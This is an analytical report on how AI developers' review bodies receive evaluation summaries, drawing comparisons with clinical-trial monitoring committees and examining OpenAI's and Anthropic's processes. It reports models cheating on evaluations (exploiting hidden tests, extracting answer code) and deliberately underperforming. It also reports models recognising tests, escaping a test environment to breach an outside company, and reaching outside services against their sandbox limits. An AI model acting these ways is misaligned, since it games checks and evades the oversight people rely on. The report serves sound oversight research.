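The first results looked excellent, and the FDA approved the drug. The trial's data access plan allowed only a small "unblinded team" at the company to see those results, but the FDA later learned that more than 100 people had seen them, including the board of directors. In March 2015 the monitoring committee reviewed the second batch of data, saw that most of the apparent benefit had gone, and recommended that the trial continue with its results kept confidential. On the same day, the company made the first batch public in a securities filing about a patent that claimed a positive effect on cardiovascular outcomes.

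The steering committee then recommended ending the trial, and the company agreed. The trial had recorded 243 events, 64% of the target. Because of the irregularities, it could no longer reliably show whether the drug raised the risk by 40%, and the company would have to run a new trial to find out.

LIGHT is strong evidence that early results can mislead and that an internal firewall can fail when a company has a commercial use for the results behind it. But it is poor evidence on whether the reporting statistician needs to be independent. The plan entitled part of the company to see the results, so an outside statistician would not have prevented that. Fleming and colleagues also don't suggest that the committee received a slanted report. The committee had the later data and knew that the published claim was out of date, but it had no power to stop the company from making the claim.

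In AstraZeneca's US trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, the monitoring board's objection became public. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic disease. The board, which had seen the data itself, told the company and US health officials that the announcement might be based on outdated information. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published the board's concern within a day. AstraZeneca said its figure used data up to 17 February, and on 25 March it released a fuller analysis that put efficacy at 76%.

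The board could make this objection only because it knew more than what the company chose to announce. But the dispute was about what AstraZeneca told the public, so it doesn't show whether an employee or an outsider would have served the board better. The correction mainly affected trust in the company, since a fall from 79% to 76% efficacy hardly changes the case for a vaccine.

### Early-phase trials

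Most of this argument is about phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies rely on for approval. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly test safety and dose, often in the first people to take a drug. Phase 2 trials test for early signs that the drug works.

PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, objected that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance was written with late-stage trials in mind (quoted in Hayes, 2024, *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*). It argued that early trials are often exploratory, so the sponsor's study team must have access to the data throughout, and an independent statistician between the sponsor and the committee may therefore be unnecessary.

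The objection has come up before in clinical trials. At the FDA's 2001 meeting, the statistician Janet Wittes said the phase 1 committees she had sat on were "singularly ineffective" because the trials moved too fast for them. She wanted every phase 1 trial of a novel treatment to have a clear safety plan, with flexibility about who carried it out. LeRoy Walters of Georgetown University agreed that a full committee was often unnecessary but still wanted someone independent to look at the data, to guard against self-deception by an investigator trying something new. That person could work for the same company. For a company's early trials, DeMets and colleagues similarly suggest an internal committee of employees who work on other projects, perhaps with outside advisers.

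AI development looks more like an early-phase trial than a late one, because the team producing the results uses them to find faults and change the model. PhRMA's argument therefore applies fairly well to AI as an argument against secrecy. Walters's worry about self-deception also applies, since a team that has spent months on a model will find it hard to notice that it has read an ambiguous result too generously. The comparison is weakest on what happens after a good result. A good phase 1 result leads to a larger trial with stricter controls, whereas a good result in a developer's final evaluations can lead directly to public release.

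## What can change between an evaluation log and the summary a reviewer reads?

A developer's producing team makes about eight choices between setting up a test and reporting its result. It chooses which version of the model to test and how hard to try to draw out its abilities. After the runs, it decides which to discard as broken and how to count refusals and runs in which the model cheated. Then it chooses which average to report, what to compare it with, and which caveats to pass on. Two or three of these choices can move a model across a threshold.

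### An invented example

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. One model makes 200 attempts, and the scoring program marks 30 as successes.

| How the team counts | Successes | Attempts | Rate | Against the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, as scored | 30 | 200 | 15.0% | Below |
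| Without 60 failures caused by tool crashes and refusals | 30 | 140 | 21.4% | Above |
| The same, with 6 successes that exploited the scorer counted as failures | 24 | 140 | 17.1% | Below |

There is a reasonable case for each row. The first uses the scorer's marks unchanged. The second leaves out crashes and refusals because they don't show whether the model could have done the task. The third does too, and it also doesn't count runs as successes if the model tricked the scorer, because the model didn't do the task. A reviewer who reads only "17.1%, below the threshold" would not know that the same logs can give 21.4%.

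Leaving out the 60 attempts biases the success rate unless they would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the rest. The rate is too high if the tools crashed mostly on the hardest tasks, and too low if the model mostly refused tasks it was good at. With the six exploits counted as failures, the rate over all 200 attempts could be anywhere from 12% (if all 60 would have failed) to 42% (if all 60 would have succeeded). To narrow that range, the team would have to rerun the 60 attempts with working tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

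The result is also subject to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 24 in 140 is about 12% to 24%, which includes the threshold.

### The model and the help it gets

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a test on an early one may miss abilities that appear later. Results also depend on the model's safeguards. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with its safeguards removed. Testing the released version gives a better idea of what ordinary users will get, while a version that doesn't refuse is more useful for estimating what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards.

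Testers can also vary in how much they do to draw out a model's abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. They can write better instructions, supply better tools or allow more time. Kirgis and colleagues collect several examples of its effect. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The research group Epoch AI found that a better scaffold (the prompts, tools and control program around a model) could add as much as 20% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

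The token budget for each attempt (how much text the model can read and write, measured in chunks called tokens) has a similar effect. In one set of cybersecurity evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, up to 50 million. In a 2026 comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its own cyber tasks. The tasks differ, so the gain may not carry over, but a better-funded attacker could plausibly do better than the score suggests.

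A high reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that a model reasons much, though. UK AISI once set several models' reasoning to "high" and found from the transcripts that two of them had hardly used any. More reasoning also may not improve accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that it left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

### Broken runs and refusals

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* provides the clearest case of refusals distorting a test of dangerous capabilities. The institute gave nine models 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and examined the resulting 6,390 transcripts. In each task, the model had to find and submit a hidden string of text, called a flag. The newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

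About 30% of the transcripts from another model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer recorded these attempts as failures. UK AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score could not show whether it was able to solve those tasks.

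It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) sort hacking transcripts into four categories, from earnest attempts to persistent refusals. They widened the category of indirect refusal after noticing that some models gave up and called the task unsolvable. That is sensible if the aim is to find runs worth repeating. But a model may also give up because a task is too hard for it, and a team that used the wider category to discard refusals would throw out some real failures and inflate the score.

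Faulty tests are common as well. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine tests, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then used Docent, a Transluce tool that searches transcripts with language models, to examine 1,634 of them from three of the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle that wasn't part of the challenge, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, so the share of unfair failures may be lower than 40%.

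The logs also exposed a fault that made scores too high. One agent for the airline customer-service test came with worked examples, some of which were real questions from the test. There was no sign of this in the scores, and the researchers found it only after they had finished and paid for the runs. They excluded all of that agent's results.

Grading errors can be large even when a test otherwise works. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

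### Runs that cheated

The results of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol varied most with how cheating was treated. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

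| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, under the usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures. This rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

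Cheating has affected other scores much less. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old evaluation logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of the logs, depending on the test and the kind of cheating, and they treat these figures as lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI identified only four cases of a model solving a task by finding its solution online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Effects this small would matter only for a model already close to a threshold.

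In 2026 UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for attempts to cheat, successful or not, and found them in every model it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that the institute reviews the transcripts behind its published scores by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in them.

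The totals also depend on how each evaluator defines cheating. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or if the rules forbid it. CAISI counts any action that exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the task works, even if the action breaks no explicit rule. CAISI's highest figure, 4.8%, comes from a test in which models crashed a server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the intended security flaw. A reviewer worried about sabotage might reasonably count those attacks as successes.

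Some of the most worrying behaviour doesn't raise the score. UK AISI once set up a hacking task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it would count only as another failure in a pass rate.

### Which average, and compared with what

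Another invented model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at each task. A summary could report its average success rate (50%), the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts (about 97%), or the share it solves all five times (about 3%). The at-least-once measure suits many danger tests, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while the all-five measure suits a product that customers have to rely on.

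METR's time horizon involves a similar choice. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the curve that it fits to each model's successes and failures. In an equivalent form, the chance of success at a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at half of four-hour tasks and at 80% of one-hour tasks. A writer could accurately report its time horizon as four hours or, at the stricter 80% standard, as one hour.

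Statistical details that few readers would think to ask about can also matter. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 4o4 AI's summary of a METR note, reports that METR found a mistake in how it had fitted these curves, and that correcting it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. When the required success rate is very high, faults in the test can determine the result. METR (2026) points out that if broken tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, its estimate of every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

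The choice of baseline can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The announcement says the older model ran without its production safeguards, so the 48% may be higher than the rate its users would have seen. Rates for both models with and without safeguards would show how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

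Two models with similar scores can also differ in ways that matter more than the score. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the airline tasks in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar headline scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to comply.

### The caveats that survive

METR does not consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A summary that put "11.3 hours" next to "below the threshold" would suggest that METR had based its judgement on that figure.

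METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. A reader who sees only the result copied into another document will probably not learn this.

Caveats that can be expressed as a range are easy to keep in a summary. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR reported a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and gave the range, 75 to 350 minutes, in the same sentence. Other caveats are harder to keep, and the most important of these is that the model may have known it was being tested.

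Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly warns that capable models may moderate their performance. Logs contain some direct evidence of this. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get some physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty. The score alone would have suggested a lack of ability.

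A test can reveal to the model that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues note that this was discovered only later. A low rate of harmful behaviour means less if the model could see that it was in a benchmark, but a writer can leave this flaw out of the summary and still report every figure correctly.

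Reviewers can't settle this kind of question from the logs either. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their visible reasoning, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. When the institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A model's failure to mention the test in its reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

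### Why reviewers still need summaries

The runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* contain about 2.5 billion tokens, though some of the text is repeated. At three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page, that is nearly four million pages, far more than a 150-page report from a monitoring committee. At two minutes per page, one person would need about 60 working years to read it all.

Single runs have become very long too. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an AI agent was researching and writing a machine-learning paper. It set up helper agents 79 times. Together, the agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the helpers. Pilditch and colleagues labelled each phase of the work and placed the labels on a timeline. This summary showed that most of the effort had gone into operations and writing, with little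 sustained work on forming hypotheses, a pattern that someone reading the raw log page by page could easily miss.

People who don't know the test can also misread raw logs. In UK AISI's study of hacking transcripts, one model ended an attempt with a long message that began "My dearest friend" and said it could not continue because the program files were missing. The model may have given up, or the files may have been missing, in which case the run was broken and the team should discard or repeat it. UK AISI treated such messages as signs of resignation, but nobody could tell from the message alone which had happened. When CAISI has language models review transcripts, it therefore also gives them the original score and the intended solution.

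Even people who know a test well can disagree about its logs. When a team at Amazon checked the same 50 airline tasks as Kirgis and colleagues, it judged 24 faulty and they judged 25, but the two groups agreed on only 41 of the 50. Two language models flagged 35 and 33 of the tasks. The models' instructions covered only runs that the scorer had failed, so they could not find runs that it had wrongly passed.

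A reviewer who has little time and doesn't know the test might open three transcripts, find one alarming and give it too much weight. A competent summary prevents this mistake. Dubois and colleagues advise using single examples to illustrate a finding and basing the conclusion on figures for the whole set.

### What a summary needs for a reader to check it

A reader should be able to recalculate the headline figure under different rules. In the invented example, the summary would need only four numbers for a reader to rebuild all three rows of the table: 24 legitimate solutions, 6 exploits of the scorer, 110 failures, and 60 attempts that ended in a refusal or a tool crash. Reporting crashes and refusals separately would be better still, because a reader might want to exclude one but not the other.

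The summary should also state the test conditions beside the result. For example, the caption to UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives the number of tasks (70), the attempts at each (five) and the token limit. For a dangerous capability test, the summary should also state which checkpoint was tested, which safeguards were active and how testers tried to draw out the capability. Any comparison model should be tested under the same conditions, or the summary should explain the difference.

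Pilditch and colleagues warn that a series of defensible decisions about how to analyse transcripts can add up to a finding that nobody can reproduce, so the reader needs to know when the team made those decisions. If the team decided before the runs how to treat refusals and cheating, the summary should say so and give the rule. If it decided afterwards, the summary should show the result under the main alternatives, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

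Reviewers should be able to trace each important claim in a summary back to its evidence. In Transect's reports, a reader can click from a label such as "writing the paper" to the point in the transcript where the agent did it. Pilditch and colleagues want evaluators to keep the source transcripts, the list of runs they selected and the settings of any model used for labelling. CAISI suggests that evaluators share their transcripts or, failing that, information about how they configured and reviewed the test.

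## What does OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group see?

OpenAI's review body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments. Before a release, it receives a report on what the model can do and, where the risks call for it, another on the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, sets the rules for both reports. The policy doesn't specify who compiles them or guarantee the group access to evaluation logs. The group can seek information beyond a report in several ways, but how often it does so is not public.

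### From test scores to a recommendation

The framework dates from 15 April 2025 and covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

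Every covered model first goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests used as proxies for a dangerous ability. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. After reading the report, the SAG can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for more evidence.

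The way the team counts its results matters most when the scores are low. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. The hypothetical hacking model described earlier scored 15%, 17.1% or 21.4% against a 20% threshold, depending on how its testers counted crashes, refusals and cheating. A SAG that saw only the 17.1% figure could reasonably recommend nothing further. A note about the 60 excluded attempts would give it a reason to look more closely, but the report would include that note only if the people compiling it thought the exclusions worth mentioning.

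The framework's testing rules remove some of these choices. Testers should use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffold and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. If a model deliberately underperforms, testers should work around this or assume a cautious upper limit. A team that followed these rules would avoid the mass refusals that spoiled UK AISI's test of model B4, but it would still have to decide which runs were broken and how to count runs in which the model cheated.

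The Safeguards Report lists how a release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each of these risks, and the evidence that the protections work. It should also include any notable limitations and an assessment of the remaining risk. The SAG then judges for itself whether the safeguards are sufficient. But the report's writers have already given the SAG their own answer to that question, and although they may well be right, the group's discussion starts from their view. In a clinical trial, Fisher and colleagues would have the statistician's report leave the conclusions to the committee.

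### Who compiles the reports?

The 2025 framework does not specify which team compiles the reports. Test results "are compiled" into the Capabilities Report, and the wording for the Safeguards Report is only "we compile". The first version, from December 2023, was more specific. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a dedicated Preparedness team would run the evaluations and "synthesize reports".

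In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described the Preparedness team as the one that identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities. So the same people were probably running the tests and writing them up when the new framework appeared two months later. The new framework requires neither this arrangement nor a separate analyst.

The framework also doesn't provide for giving the SAG evaluation logs. It comes closest in a list of possible safeguards for AI agents, where OpenAI suggests recording every action in a database that nobody can edit and having monitors search it for signs of harm. The suggestion concerns agents in use, but the same method would suit test runs, because a SAG member could then check a report against a record that its writers couldn't alter.

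OpenAI promises to document the reports to the SAG, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who ran the tests might notice a figure that looked wrong and raise it through the company's procedure for concerns. This check is useful, but it relies on someone choosing to speak up, and the engineer, like the SAG, gets a summary.

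### Looking behind a report

OpenAI gives the SAG four main ways to go beyond the two reports.

| What the SAG can do | Limits |
|---|---|
| Review "all other relevant materials" | The framework doesn't specify who selects them or whether they include logs |
| Ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by experts to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation | Outside evaluators take part only when available and feasible |
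| Ask for more tests of the safeguards | The group should try to keep its requests targeted and avoid disruption |
| Get an independent expert's opinion on the evidence | Optional, and the expert may not know much about AI |

The right to review other materials is broad enough to cover logs, so the chair could ask for them. But the framework doesn't require the producing team to provide them, and a member would need some idea of what to look for among thousands of transcripts.

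Deep dives are more powerful because they produce new evidence, and the framework's examples include any other activity the SAG requests. If the SAG doubted the 17.1%, it could ask the team to repeat the 60 excluded attempts with working tools, or ask for an outside test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. However, an outsider who runs new tests learns about the model and may learn nothing about whether the original report was fair. To judge that, the outsider would have to see the original logs.

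The independent expert is the nearest equivalent to a trial's reporting statistician, because the expert examines the evidence that the SAG receives. The role is mainly meant for specialists in fields such as biology. A biologist could recognise that a laboratory task was unrealistic but might not spot a bug in the program that scored it. The expert's opinion becomes part of the analysis presented to the SAG, but the framework doesn't specify whether the SAG receives it separately or within material that the producing team has assembled.

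The SAG will use most of these powers only if something in the report has already made it suspicious. In the blood-substitute trial, the statistician noticed the extra deaths and told the committee, which hadn't known to ask about them. OpenAI's framework doesn't similarly require anyone outside the team producing the results to check the logs unprompted and report problems to the SAG.

### Appointments and the board

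OpenAI's leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO designates) appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and the chair makes any final decision for the group. OpenAI explicitly describes the SAG's role as advisory. The SAG makes recommendations to the leadership, which can reject them or decide without the group taking part.

These terms affect how freely the group can ask questions. A member who delays a launch by demanding logs inconveniences the person who decides whether to reappoint them. Drug companies also appoint their monitoring committees and can reject their advice, but the members usually have careers elsewhere, and a separate statistician gives them the data.

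The group's leadership may also have changed. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal was leading the SAG. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places this committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them or require a different course. The committee can also demand any reports and information the board needs for its oversight, which could include logs. But under the Preparedness Framework it demands them from OpenAI's leadership, so the answer could pass through both the people who wrote the original report and the executives who approved the launch. The embedded assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of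 embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, could be a second source.

### A framework under revision

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the company had underestimated what the model could do.

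A review body that relies on other people's estimates of a model's ability will repeat this kind of mistake. But the episode isn't evidence that anyone gave the SAG a misleading report, because a company can underestimate a model even when its reviewers have read everything.

OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. It used the Preparedness Framework, so the framework was still in force. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

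OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is still the best guide to the two reports. OpenAI has since added other requirements around them.

#### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines. The company wants to require structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

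The guidelines would move the scrutiny earlier, because a Capabilities Report normally comes before a release, whereas a safety case would come before more training. They would also change what a reviewer reads, because the writer of a safety case argues for a conclusion and selects evidence to support it. The reviewer then has to look for evidence the writer left out, which is difficult for someone who sees only the finished argument, however well organised it is.

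It is unclear who writes OpenAI's safety cases. The researchers who run a training job are the obvious choice because they know the most about it, but they also have the most to lose if the job stops. It is also unclear whether the SAG must approve each case, though the company's next document suggests that the group has at least some part in the process.

#### Reviews between stages

That document is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages, and a model can move to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

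| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Evidence it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests it in an isolated environment | Monitoring of the model, and continual attempts to break the isolation |
| Internal deployment | Lets employees use it for real work | Before this stage, tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can detect misconduct, including replays of recorded coding sessions |
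| External deployment | Releases it to people and organisations outside | Before release, more safety tests, outside tests of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use |

The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, 日本時事新聞 reports, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. "May" suggests that some models could move between stages without SAG review. It is unclear who reviews those models, or whether the reviewers are separate from the people who supply the evidence.

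The alerts could give reviewers information that the 2025 reports might lack, because they come from employees' ordinary work with the model and don't depend on which tests the evaluators chose to run. OpenAI's monitors have also caught serious problems during training. On 20 September an agent exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

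It is unclear whether the SAG receives the alerts themselves, a digest written by the evaluators, or neither. If it received the alerts, it could compare them with the evaluators' account of how the model behaves. It could do this less well with a digest, because the same evaluators would have written it.

OpenAI's rules on disclosing incidents also let the SAG learn of problems that the evaluators didn't think worth including in a report. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and if people disagree, the SAG decides. This works only for incidents that somebody has noticed, and the SAG may hear of them long after the release.

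### The evaluators' place in the company

The press has reported two changes to the producing team's reporting lines in 2026, and OpenAI disputes part of the second.

In July, WIRED reported that OpenAI was integrating its safety and research teams and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) says Heidecke's work had included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary by aidatumpoint, adds that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

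In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In an article based on that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) argued that no single team now had the whole picture.

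OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Constantin notes in an update that there is no dispute that work was assigned to subject leads. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time.

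The two accounts have different implications for the Capabilities Report. If the team survives under Jain, she or someone on her staff can still combine the results for biology, hacking and self-improvement and answer the SAG's questions about all of them. If the work is scattered, the SAG may get separate contributions from people who each know one part, which could make it harder to spot problems common to all the tests, such as a faulty scaffold.

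The disagreement matters less for independence, because on both accounts the evaluators work within OpenAI. If the July reports are still accurate, their managers answer to an executive responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI has not described a separate reporting line for whoever writes the SAG's reports.

#### The case for staying close to development

Chen gave a reason for the July reorganisation in a staff memo quoted by WIRED. He wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had "come down greatly". Evaluators who work beside the developers can test a new checkpoint as soon as it exists. They are also more likely to know that a tool was broken on a particular day, or that a strange transcript came from a fault in the environment.

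In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected that safeguards for stronger models would take more planning and coordination across the company than measuring the models' abilities. A safety team that hears about a model only when it is finished may be too late to influence how it is built. An executive in charge of both research and safety might also be able to stop a training run faster than a head of safety who first has to persuade the head of research.

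Merck's statisticians made much the same case for insiders in drug trials. It strongly supports letting the people close to a model design and run its tests, but it is a weaker reason to give them sole control of what the SAG reads. An executive responsible for both research and safety will face complaints if a model is late, and so will the people who work for that executive.

Short schedules make this worse. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and Chen's memo suggests that the pace had increased again by July 2026. This first affects the people who run the tests and write up the results, because they have less time to read transcripts, repeat broken runs and check unexpectedly low scores. The framework gives more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to validate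 them.

None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI skewed a result to meet a launch date. The company has also accepted some costly delays, including a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026.

### What outsiders can check

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each kind of dangerous ability and its reasons for going ahead. It can redact or summarise this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report or the SAG's questions about them.

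In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Someone outside OpenAI who reads a system card therefore can't tell whether the SAG read a fuller account, or whether any of its members opened a log before recommending a release.

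## What do review bodies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers see?

Anthropic publishes a version of the risk report that its executives approve. OpenAI doesn't promise to do the same with its own reports, so outsiders know more about how Anthropic judges its models than about how OpenAI does. Anthropic's executives, board and trustees receive the report and colleagues' criticisms of it, but the company's policy doesn't entitle any of them to the evaluation logs.

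### Who writes and approves an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may revise it in response, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
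3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the internal feedback and any outside feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no shares in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

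The criticism therefore reaches the judges along with the report. An RSO who reads that a colleague doubts a figure knows to check it, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mostly has to find its own reasons for suspicion. But the policy doesn't specify who gives the feedback, whether they can open the logs, or whether the drafters may condense the comments before the executives read them. The experts who assess the risks also write the summary, so there is no equivalent of a trial's reporting statistician.

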